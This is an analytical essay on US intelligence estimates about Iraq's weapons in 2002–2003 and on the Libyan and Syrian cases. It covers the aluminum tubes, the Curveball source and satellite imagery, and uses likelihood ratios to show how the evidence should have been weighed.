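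CIA analysts discounted Iraq's 1996 declaration because they doubted that the old tubes were 7075-T6 aluminum. The Department of Energy replied that Iraq was unlikely to have falsely claimed to own an alloy that the United Nations forbade it to have. The IAEA tested the old tubes in February 2003 and found that they were 7075-T6.

In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the Medusa rocket's exact specifications, to see whether the tubes could be for Iraq's copy of it. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, although that judgment was in dispute and the specifications would have helped to check it. The request might have failed, since the Army center reported that November that attempts to get the specifications had not succeeded. But it would have taken almost no effort, and a close match would have been strong evidence that the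 tubes were for rockets. The CIA obtained the specifications from Italy in November 2003. They were slightly less strict than what Iraq had asked for and slightly stricter than those for comparable American rockets.

The CIA and the DIA had a better argument based on the tolerances, the deviations from a specified size that a buyer will accept. Iraq wanted its tubes made more precisely than a cheap rocket seemed to require. The Department of Energy agreed that this was odd, but pointed out that the tolerances were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges. Iraq would also have had to machine the tubes to make rotors, which would have wasted the precision it had paid for. Energy added that inexperienced engineers who copy someone else's design often demand more precision than they need. The tolerances were therefore somewhat surprising whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges,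 and were weak evidence for either use.

The estimate was wrong to treat the price of the tubes as a sign that the purchase mattered to Iraq's leadership. It said that Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube, which it called "high". An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. Albright, who interviewed the middleman in Jordan, puts the price of the original order at about $15 a tube.

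### The fit with centrifuges

The CIA compared the tubes with two early types of centrifuge, named after the engineers Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams. Albright gives these dimensions:

| | Length | Diameter | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq ordered | 900 mm | 81 mm outside | 3.3 mm |
| Tubes for Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket | 900 mm | 81 mm outside | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe-type rotor | Under about 400 mm for a rotor this wide | 58 to 100 mm | 0.3 to 1 mm |
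| Beams-type rotor of the 1940s | 1,016 mm | 78 mm inside | 6.3 mm |

The CIA found that the tubes were close in diameter to a Zippe rotor. To explain their thick walls, it cited a Beams-type centrifuge that Iraq had worked on in the 1980s, whose rotor walls were slightly over 3 mm thick. It also argued that Zippe's published report, which does not state a wall thickness, was consistent with walls of up to 2.8 mm. The Department of Energy disputed this. A match on one dimension is weaker evidence the more designs an analyst can choose from, and the tubes did not match any single centrifuge as closely as they matched the rocket. The Beams machine was also an unpromising model, since Beams himself had never got it past the pilot stage and Iraq had dropped it in 1989 for better designs.

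The Department of Energy objected mainly that Iraq already had better centrifuge designs. Scientists at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, concluded that rotors made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype that Iraq had built before 1991 with German help did four to five times as much enrichment per machine. With the tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 working centrifuges to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, and the department noted that no proliferating country had ever run so many.

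The number of tubes was even harder to explain if they were meant for centrifuges. Iraq could have cut each tube into two rotors, so 60,000 tubes would have made 120,000 centrifuges. The Department of Energy estimated 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, enough to produce 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, or eight to ten weapons' worth. The quantity made more sense for rockets. Iraq had declared 160,000 such tubes after the 1991 war, but it had used some and let others spoil, and by 1998 only about 50,000 were left.

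A centrifuge has many other parts. The CIA estimated that Iraq would need 25,000 machines to make two weapons a year. According to Albright, these would have required 50,000 end caps and 25,000 each of upper bearings, lower bearings and outer casings. No agency detected Iraq trying to buy them. This lack of evidence was more informative than the failure to detect a nuclear program in 1990, because Iraq had made little effort to hide the tube order and would probably have left similar traces if it had tried to buy the other parts. But it was not conclusive, since Iraq might have planned to make the parts itself or buy them later.

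The CIA had a reasonable answer to the charge that the design was inefficient. Iraq had built its better centrifuges only with foreign engineers and imported carbon-fiber rotors, and without them it might have settled for a worse design. In 1991, inspectors had also found Iraq enriching uranium by a method the United States had long since abandoned, so an obsolete design did not rule out a enrichment program. These points made the centrifuge theory possible, though not more likely than the theory that the tubes were for a rocket they fitted exactly. The WMD Commission accordingly calls the CIA's view on the design's inefficiency more defensible than its view on rockets.

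### The spin tests

The CIA hired contractors to find out whether the tubes were strong enough to serve as rotors. In the first test, they spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) without first balancing it, which would be necessary to reach full speed. The estimate reported the result as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable and said that faster tests would follow.

The contractors ran those tests in January 2003, aiming to spin the tubes at 90,000 rpm, about the operating speed of a Zippe centrifuge of that diameter. Their first findings suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not distinguished failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors then supplied a "correction" with new data, which the CIA took as showing that the tubes could run at 90,000 rpm, but the Department of Energy was not persuaded.

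The CIA's first report, in late January 2003, described five spin tests of the tubes. Four had failed or been cut short because of imbalance or equipment problems, and in the fifth a section of tube had supposedly run at 90,000 rpm for two hours. In May, after the invasion of Iraq, the CIA issued a corrected version that listed 31 tests. Only one section had run at 90,000 rpm without visible damage, and it ran for 65 minutes. Three others had reached between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, but vibration had bent them.

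The CIA concluded that the tubes were strong enough because one had reached operating speed. The Energy Department's analysts replied that a rotor must run at that speed day and night for years, so it should withstand about 20 percent more, or 108,000 rpm, and these tubes had failed well short of that. The two sides had not agreed on a passing standard beforehand because the CIA had run the tests without Energy. A CIA analyst later told Senate staff that the agency had been trying to prove some things it wanted to prove. A former senior official told the WMD Commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* recounts that the Senate Intelligence Committee sharply criticized how the CIA first reported the results.

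The Energy Department had the stronger argument about strength, because an hour's run is weak evidence that a tube would last for years. But even a clean pass would not have settled the dispute, since every agency already accepted, from ordinary engineering calculations, that tubes of this alloy could be made into rotors. The agencies were arguing about what Iraq intended, and the test, like a dangerous capability evaluation of an AI model, measured only what was possible. Only a clear failure could have helped much, by showing that Iraq could not have used the tubes as rotors without reworking them.

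### From "could be used" to "is intended"

The CIA acknowledged in its reports to senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the purpose of the tubes, but it stressed that all of them thought the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. Many CIA and DIA analysts came to treat this agreement as evidence that Iraq was restarting its program. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, went further in public. She told CNN on September 8, 2002, that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs", which none of the agencies had found. The disagreement was public by October, when Albright's institute reported that government analysts thought the tubes might have a non-nuclear use (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

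Likelihood ratios show why "could be used" was such weak evidence. An analyst starts with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Using invented numbers, suppose the analyst remembers 1991 and starts at four to one, or 80 percent, that the tubes are for centrifuges.

| Evidence | Probability if the tubes are for centrifuges | Probability if they are for rockets | Likelihood ratio |
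|---|---|---|---|
| The tubes are strong enough to make rotors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Iraq hides the purchase behind middlemen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The tubes have exactly the dimensions of Iraq's rocket | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1/18 |

The first three rows leave the odds at four to one. The alloy is equally strong whatever the buyer wants it for. The United Nations barred Iraq from importing such tubes outside its supervision for any purpose, so Iraq had reason to use middlemen in either case. Iraq would also have said "rockets" whether or not it was true. The last row multiplies the odds by 1/18, which gives 4/18, or a probability of about 18 percent that the tubes were for centrifuges. Even an analyst who strongly suspected centrifuges at first should have concluded that rockets were much more likely.

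Suppose the analyst finds each of the first three items slightly suspicious, gives each a likelihood ratio of two, and leaves out the dimensions. The odds rise from 4:1 to 32:1 (4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32), a probability of about 97 percent, on evidence that should not have changed them.

The CIA could fairly have objected that Iraq was good at deception and might have ordered rocket-sized tubes as a cover. If that possibility gave a centrifuge builder a 30 percent chance of choosing those exact dimensions, the likelihood ratio in the last row would be 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the probability of centrifuges would fall only to 57 percent. If a centrifuge builder were just as likely as a rocket maker to choose them, the probability would stay at 80 percent. Suspecting deception is a good reason to give innocent-looking evidence less weight, but such evidence raises the probability of guilt only if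 a guilty party would be *more* likely than an innocent one to produce it.

Some analysts went beyond that limit. The Army center called Iraq's rocket explanation "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports about the agencies' disagreement. But Iraq had declared its rocket tubes in 1996, years before the disagreement began. The WMD Commission concluded that for some analysts the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved", because they counted evidence both for and against it as support.

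The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that they could not imagine concluding that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program unless a very well-placed and reliable human source had told them so. They had no such source, so no evidence they were likely to receive could have changed their minds. American policy required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, which a government can reasonably demand of a state that has lied to inspectors for years. But Iraq's failure to meet this obligation to the United Nations made a weapons program more probable only if an Iraq without a program would have been more likely to comply than one with a program.

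In September 2002 the CIA asked a panel of centrifuge experts to reassess whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges or rockets. The panel worked mainly from documents the CIA had given it and reported a day after receiving them. It found the tubes consistent with centrifuges and inconsistent with rockets. The panel had the Army center's mistaken analysis, so its finding added little support for the centrifuge theory.

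State Department analysts tried to make their doubts known. Carl Ford, who headed the department's intelligence bureau, told senior officials before the war that Iraq might not have restarted its program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

### What investigators found in Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and made the tubes one of their main subjects of investigation. They found the Nasser factory producing rockets from the old tubes, many of which had corroded outdoors. The corrosion explained why Iraq had requested a protective coating on the new ones. In March 2003, before the invasion began that month, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director, told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

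The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991. It found that rocket production best explained the tubes, and found no design for a centrifuge with an 81-millimeter rotor. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, said making rotors from the tubes would have been possible but impractical. Iraq already owned 500 tons of 120-millimeter aluminum shafts, a better diameter for a centrifuge, and was using them to help make rockets.

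Some of the evidence also fit poorly with the rocket explanation. Iraq had earlier built rockets from less precise tubes, and shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality domestic tubes while still trying to import better ones. The Survey Group attributed this largely to inefficiency and fear. The head of the arms organization made unreasonable demands and wanted quick results. His engineers had no time to work out why their rockets were inaccurate, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed this, but needed only to allow that a rocket engineer might have some reason for the tight tolerances.

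The search found one sign of lasting nuclear ambition. The former head of the centrifuge program had kept a full set of blueprints and some components at his home since 1991, to be ready if the work resumed. These would have helped Iraq restart a program, but they were not evidence that it had done so. By late 2004 the CIA's analysts agreed that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but as of March 2005 the agency had not published a correction.

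## Iraq in 2002: biological and chemical claims, and the dispute over what went wrong

The agencies had far less to examine for biological and chemical weapons than they had with the aluminum tubes. They based their biological judgment mainly on the claims of an Iraqi defector they had never been able to question, and their chemical judgment mainly on satellite photographs of trucks. Yet in the October 2002 estimate they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had both kinds of weapon, while giving their nuclear judgment only "moderate confidence".

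After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no such arsenal. According to the WMD Commission's summary of the group's findings, Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and apparently its undeclared biological weapons at about the same time. Searchers recovered dozens of chemical munitions, all dating from before the 1991 war. Part of this account comes from prisoners, and the Iraq Survey Group warned that some of them attributed knowledge to people who could not contradict them, such as the dead. But its teams also searched the suspected sites, and their findings agreed with the prisoners' denials.

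### Curveball

Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, whom American officials code-named Curveball. He said Iraq had built mobile plants to make biological agents out of sight of UN inspectors. According to an annex by the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he claimed there were seven units, three of which had begun production. He also named six sites and several engineers.

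His reports changed what the agencies wrote. In the late 1990s they had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" but added that they could not confirm production. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons center was writing that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units.

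Nobody on the American side had established who Curveball was. The German service that handled him passed on what he said but refused to let Americans question him. The DIA's service made no attempt to check his background. It considered itself a "conduit" and thought that analysts validated a source when they found his reports credible. The CIA's analysts found Curveball's reports credible because they were detailed, technically sound and consistent with satellite images of some of the places he described. But a chemical engineer could have invented a story that met those standards. Neither organization checked whether he had been where he said he had been, because each left that to the other.

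There were several warnings that Curveball might be unreliable. The German service had said that he spoke no English, but an American official who met him once, in May 2000, found that he spoke it very well and appeared to have a hangover. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it believed much of his reporting but found some of his behavior "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators". That autumn a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. The official added that his service would deny this if asked.

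The best clue that Curveball's account was wrong came from 2001 images, which showed a wall across the path he said trailers used to drive in and out of a particular site. Analysts set the discrepancy aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. They also attributed other gaps in the evidence to concealment. A CIA memorandum on the mobile plants argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

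In December 2002 the CIA held a heated meeting about Curveball, an Iraqi source handled by German intelligence. An officer from the division that dealt with the German service argued that nobody had vetted him, and that his information had been richest when he needed help with resettlement. An analyst from the weapons center defended him and prevailed. A memorandum the next day listed reasons for believing him, including that buildings he had described existed and that American contractors had found his design would work. Both could also be true if he were an engineer who had once visited the buildings and invented the rest.

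Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. He had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him of the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, but both deny it. The Commission was confident that the doubts had reached McLaughlin in some form, but noted that they grew milder whenever someone wrote them down or passed them up the hierarchy.

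Investigators in Iraq later learned that Curveball had lost his government job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. He claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May and presumed he had lied to win asylum. The CIA had at first presented two trailers captured by American forces as the mobile plants he had described, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

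### How one source came to look like several

In the October 2002 estimate the agencies attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. There were four, but they contributed very unequally:

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA withdrew them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
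| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A fourth source | 1 | It also proved problematic, but the details remain secret |

The third man's report should not have been in the estimate. In May 2002 the DIA's service issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his earlier reporting or attach the notice to it. An analyst who came across the report therefore had to remember the notice and recognize the report as his, which was not always clear from the text. By July analysts were using it again, and it went into the estimate and then into Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings held to check the speech, but did not realize that the passage came from this man.

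False corroboration is so damaging because agreement between independent sources is powerful evidence. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that the mobile plants exist and thinks each source's report is four times as likely if they do. One report raises the probability to 80 percent. Four independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, which is more than 99 percent. If three of the four are worthless, the analyst should still be at 80 percent. (These figures are invented, and a fair ratio for Curveball would have been lower than four.)

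Repetition had a similar effect on senior officials. They read short daily items under striking headlines, and many of the items were based on information from the same few people. When one official asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another item, which others read as new information. Even analysts often could not tell from a series of CIA reports whether several people had said the same thing or one person had repeated it.

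The error in the biological assessment also affected the chemical one. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The inference was reasonable, but it made the chemical judgment depend on Curveball as well. A reader who saw high confidence in both judgments would have thought that each independently supported the other.

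### The tanker trucks

Until 2002 the agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 metric tons of chemical agent and could resume production quickly. In the October estimate they raised the figure to 100 to 500 tons, "much of it added in the last year", and said Iraq was again making mustard gas and three nerve agents. They admitted they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. The low end of the new range came mostly from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old materials, and the high end from practical considerations such as how much Iraq had owned before 1991.

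The claim of new production came mainly from photographs. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material at about 11 sites, many of them ammunition depots. Some were "Samarra-type" tankers, which Iraq had regularly used when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts reasoned in four steps:

1. The tankers meant that a shipment was chemical.
2. There were many such shipments, so chemical weapons were already moving through the army's supply system.
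3. Iraq must therefore have added to its stockpile within the past year.
4. To do so, it must have restarted production.

The argument depended on its first step, which treated tanker trucks as a sign of chemical weapons. A tanker at an ammunition depot may also be there to supply water or fight fires. Iraq's past use of such trucks showed that they often accompanied chemical weapons, but not how often they appeared without them, so analysts could not calculate a likelihood ratio from it. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite images re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks. With the help of inspections and interviews with former commanders, it concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

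More frequent satellite imaging may be an even simpler explanation for the apparent surge in activity. The United States more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites during 2001 and 2002, and expanded it again in March 2002, the month when analysts began to notice the shipments. If a tanker visits a depot one day in ten, a satellite that photographs the depot 10 times a year will catch it about once, and one that photographs it 100 times will catch it about ten times. The share of pictures showing a tanker is still one in ten, because the depot is no busier. Analysts could have corrected for this by comparing those shares at sites that satellites had covered for years, but Al Musayyib and many of the depots had no such record. Analysts also did not know how much the coverage had changed, because the people who directed the satellites had not made it clear.

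Human sources added little, and analysts interpreted their reports too generously. One defector, a chemist, said that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts knew this was absurd but kept his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilize the nerve agent VX. Another source reported that a castor-oil factory could make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts took the report to mean that the factory could make both. A confused witness may still have seen something real, but if analysts drop or repair the impossible parts of a report, the rest will tend to match what they already believed.

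### Whether politics bent the judgments

The Commission blamed poor collection and poor analysis, and cleared the analysts of yielding to political pressure. It interviewed the analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons, and all of them denied that pressure had changed any judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had reached the same conclusion in an earlier inquiry. But the president's order setting up the Commission did not authorize it to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence.

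The Commission's own evidence suggests that policy had a subtler influence. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a post Paul Pillar then held, described to the Commission a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly took war for granted, though he did not think this had dictated their view of the weapons. Analysts also said that, with American troops about to face whatever Iraq had, they had leaned toward the worst case. They did not tell readers of the estimate about this. Policy could affect the estimate in this way without any official asking for it.

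The political scientist Robert Jervis and the writer Thomas Powers argued in The New York Review of Books in 2010 about whether politics explained the error. Jervis had believed that it did when he began studying the case, but had changed his mind. He pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions, that the American agencies most exposed to pressure had dissented on some points, and that most of the judgments came before the pressure. He was most impressed that the CIA had refused to affirm a link between Saddam Hussein and terrorism, which the White House also wanted. He reasoned that analysts who were giving the administration what it wanted should have affirmed that link too.

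Powers replied that the estimate was wrong on every point, and always in the direction the White House needed. He denied that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had shared the American view, and noted that Germany had warned the CIA about Curveball. In his view, the CIA never really disagrees with a president on an issue the president cares about.

The dates support Jervis on biological weapons. The agencies raised that estimate in 2000, before George W. Bush took office, when nobody in the White House was seeking a case for invasion. The dates support him less on chemical weapons, where the large change came in 2002, but the extra photographs that misled analysts resulted largely from a 2000 study of how to collect better intelligence on Iraq. The refusal over terrorism, which Powers concedes, is also hard to reconcile with his general rule.

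Jervis's argument from foreign services is weaker than it looks, because the Commission found that Western services had shared reports, and even analysis, without revealing their sources. Several of them could therefore have been relying on one man without knowing it. Jacques Chirac, the French president, reportedly told the UN's chief inspector that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". The comparison with terrorism shows that analysts would resist pressure to say something they did not believe. But they already agreed with the administration about Iraq's weapons, so we can't tell from their conduct how they would have treated strong evidence that Iraq had disarmed.

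Such evidence began to arrive with the inspectors, and Jervis accepts part of the charge for this period. He thinks there was "politicization late in the day", when analysts saw that war was coming and chose not to obstruct it. Powers answers that this is when it counts. Powers has the stronger argument, because the government was about to act on the estimate, and agencies that had stopped revising it could no longer warn anyone.

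The CIA also resisted correcting the estimate after the war. Two analysts at its weapons center who pressed for reassessments, one on biological and one on chemical weapons, told the Commission that they had been forced to leave. This looks more like an organization protecting its reputation than obeying the White House, though an analyst who feared for their career might have felt the same pressure either way.

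### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

Jervis also argued in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* that Iraq's record made it plausible to infer that the country still had weapons, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. The Commission largely agrees, writing that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong but "far more defensible".

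One way to test whether better analysis could have changed the conclusions is to look at the agencies that dissented, since they had much the same evidence. The State Department dissented on the nuclear program and the Energy Department on the tubes. Most agencies judged that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to spread biological agents. Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance, and the Iraq Survey Group later found that it was right. Better analysis could have changed the conclusions in these cases, because some analysts reasoned differently and reached different conclusions.

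By contrast, the Commission describes no agency that dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Two analysts at the Army's ground intelligence center thought the chemical stockpile was still no more than 100 tons, but their center did not record a dissent, and even 100 tons is a large stockpile. Before the war, several human sources had said that Iraq had no banned weapons left. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East, an explanation that was close to the truth. Officers dismissed such reports as disinformation. The reports deserved some weight, but a few unconfirmed denials could hardly have outweighed Iraq's history of false declarations. Jervis seems to be right about these weapons as of October 2002.

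UN inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002. Hans Blix, who led the search for biological and chemical weapons and missiles, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had given his teams access to every site they wanted to see. But he added, "It is not enough to open doors" (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance,' Blix tells Security*, 2003). Iraq still had not explained what had become of its old materials.

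In February 2003 Blix reported that inspectors had collected some 300 chemical and biological samples. Laboratories had tested about three-quarters of them, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. His teams had found no weapons of mass destruction, though much remained unaccounted for, and he cautioned that "we do not know every cave and corner", as UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003) records. Powell had used two satellite images to accuse Iraq of clearing a site before an inspection. Blix said the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity", according to the Mail & Guardian. The tanker evidence had this same weakness, and Blix pointed it out in public a month before the war.

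The inspectors did confirm one American claim. A panel of missile experts concluded unanimously that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. This showed that the inspectors could find violations, which makes their failure to find others more informative.

That failure should have lowered an analyst's confidence in some claims more than in others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst began at 80 percent, or odds of four to one, and that inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding signs of large-scale chemical production by March if it existed. Finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.4 and lowers the probability to about 62 percent. For a few hidden drums of anthrax, the chance of discovery might have been only 10 percent, and the probability would fall only to about 78 percent. The inspections were therefore much stronger evidence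 against the new claims of 2002, which were about active production, than against the old suspicion that Iraq had kept some of its earlier stocks.

The agencies made no such revision, and in January 2003 they repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tons. Jervis acknowledges that the CIA failed to modify its judgment in light of the inspectors' reports. It is unclear how much the United States told the inspectors about where to look. If it had given them its best leads and they had found nothing, the result would have counted heavily against the estimate. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix could say by March that his teams were able to carry out professional inspections without notice all over Iraq. *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003) recounts that the UN withdrew the inspectors on March 18 and the war began the next day.

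Jervis's claim therefore holds better for October than for March. In March, a careful analyst might still have thought it more likely than not that Iraq had some banned weapons, but would have found it hard to defend high confidence that Iraq had hundreds of tons and a working production line.

### A sound method and a wrong answer

If careful analysts could also have been wrong about Iraq, the error alone does not show that the agencies did bad work. An agency whose 80 percent judgments are well founded should still be wrong about one in five of them, and nobody can tell from a single case whether an agency's judgments are well founded. Criticism of the agencies has to rest on how they handled the evidence. For example, they relied on an unvetted source, failed to withdraw a report, and interpreted photographs without a baseline. These would have been faults even if Iraq had turned out to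 have the weapons.

Even with such faults corrected, therefore, the agencies would still have raised a false alarm. They would have told the government that Iraq probably had some weapons, but also that they inferred this mainly from its past and had almost no good current evidence. Powers thinks that the words "high confidence", together with the secrecy of the evidence, did much to persuade Congress to authorize the war. Nobody can know whether a weaker statement would have changed any votes, but it would have given officials a stronger reason to let the inspections continue.

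Even very good spying would have had limits. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy stocks and stop work. The Iraq Survey Group found that some Iraqi generals and senior defense officials had believed Iraq had a plan to use chemical weapons against an invasion, though none of them knew anything about it. An American agent who recruited one of those generals could have received a sincere but false report that Iraq had chemical weapons and was ready to use them.

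## Libya in 2003 and the Syrian reactor in 2007: estimates that largely held up

Governments usually order inquiries into intelligence after it has failed. Such an inquiry can find what the analysts did badly, but it can't establish that those faults caused the failure, because analysts who got the answer right may have had the same faults. Suppose nine of ten wrong estimates contain unstated assumptions. If nine of ten correct estimates do too, finding such an assumption doesn't help a reader tell whether an estimate is wrong. Drawing general lessons from cases picked for their bad outcome is a form of selection bias.

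Successes are also harder to study because agencies keep the details secret to protect sources they may still be using, and outsiders can check an estimate only if someone later gets inside the country. Libya and Syria are two of the few cases where that happened. Libya opened its weapons programs to inspectors in 2004, and after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, a new Syrian government let inspectors excavate the remains of a reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

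### What inspectors found in Libya

On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Inspectors began work the next month and soon sent the United States nuclear weapon designs, centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, the material that centrifuges enrich. The WMD Commission compared the inspectors' findings with American agencies' earlier assessments and judged the agencies' work mostly a success.

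The agencies did best on nuclear equipment. They knew that Libya was buying centrifuge technology and had received uranium hexafluoride, and they had reports from the 1980s that it had bought uranium concentrate from Niger in 1978. Inspections confirmed all of this. The agencies were much less accurate about what Libya could do with its purchases. In 1999 they estimated that it could have a nuclear weapon by 2015, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2007, assuming foreign help. Inspectors found the 2007 date unrealistic. Libya had made very little progress, which may have been one of Muammar Qaddafi's reasons for giving up the program.

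On chemical weapons, the agencies were right that Libya had mustard agent and bombs to deliver it, but not about the amounts. They estimated that it had produced at most about 100 metric tons of mustard, and Libya declared about 24. They also estimated that it had about 1,000 bombs of one size, while Libya declared more than 3,500 unfilled aerial munitions of various kinds. The Commission calls the agent figure an overestimate. That is a little harsh, since 24 tons is consistent with "at most 100", but a reader planning for 100 tons would have prepared for about four times what Libya declared.

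Nobody could determine whether Libya had an active biological weapons program. Most analysts believed that it had at least a small research effort and had revived it around 2000. Inspectors found only laboratories with legitimate civilian uses. One Libyan official said the program never got past planning and that Qaddafi had ended it before 1993, while a more senior official refused to discuss its purpose. The Commission attributes the agencies' limited information partly to the difficulty of recognizing such work from outside, and adds that there may have been no active program to detect.

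The missile estimates were generally accurate. Analysts had rightly doubted that Libya could build its own missiles. They also knew it was trying to extend the range of its Scuds, though they may have misjudged the scale and pace of that work.

### Why the nuclear estimate was good, and what was wrong with it

The Commission gives most of the credit to spies. American intelligence had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology and weapon designs to other governments. By 2000 it knew that some of the network's shipments were going to Libya. It later tracked the ship *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts there. The seizure of the cargo gave the United States proof that Libya found hard to deny, because centrifuge parts from a known dealer have few innocent explanations.

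The Commission also praises the analysts for changing their minds. Until 1999 they regarded Libya as an "inept bungler". When evidence of new purchases arrived, they reconsidered and ran workshops on what it might mean, though managers gave them little time for this. Some political analysts thought that Qaddafi, who wanted better relations with the West, might renounce his weapons. At their request, a CIA team that tests unusual hypotheses wrote a paper on that possibility in July 2003, five months before he did so.

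But the same analysts made a mistake that the Commission had also found in the work on Iraq, which was to equate buying equipment with being able to use it. Much of their information was about purchases, and few of them had training in what a country needs to turn parts into a working weapon. The estimates also stated only when Libya "could" have a warhead, without giving the likelihood that it would, so an official who read "as early as 2007" could not tell whether that was a forecast or a worst case.

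So although the Libya estimate largely held up, analysts had read too much into purchases, which is one of the faults that people blame for the failure in Iraq. The mistake did less damage in Libya because Libya really was trying to enrich uranium, and only the estimated date was wrong. Analysts who overread purchases will sometimes be right that a program exists, so the habit can go uncorrected through many successes.

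### The building at Al Kibar

The Syrian reactor took American agencies much longer to find. Officials described the search in the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), seven months after Israel destroyed the building. In 2001 the agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians, and older material then showed that the contacts had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 the agencies thought the contacts were probably nuclear. In 2005 they finally had a region to search, Deir ez-Zor in the eastern desert, and satellite images showed a large unidentified building in a canyon near the Euphrates, at a place they called Al Kibar.

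Analysts could not tell from the building's appearance alone that it was a reactor. Its exterior was already complete, and from above it showed none of the features they would look for, such as a massive power supply, ventilation or a cooling system. Syria had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof.

In the spring of 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of photographs taken by hand inside and outside the building during its construction. Analysts checked them against the satellite images, matching windows, doors and a ventilation duct that they could follow from an inner room out through a wall. The photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with rows of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel. Its layout closely resembled that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, which produces plutonium, the other material besides enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb. Officials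 said only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. (A reporter pointed out that the underlying British design had been available for much longer.)

The officials would not say who had taken the photographs or which country's service had obtained them, which would be a serious weakness if the case had depended on trusting the photographer. But when Syria blew up the ruins in October 2007, the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where the photographs implied they should be, including the reactor vessel and the rooms for heat exchangers. A forger with satellite images could have matched the windows, but could hardly have known what was behind the walls. This was a much stronger test of the photographs than the existence of the buildings Curveball described had been of his story.

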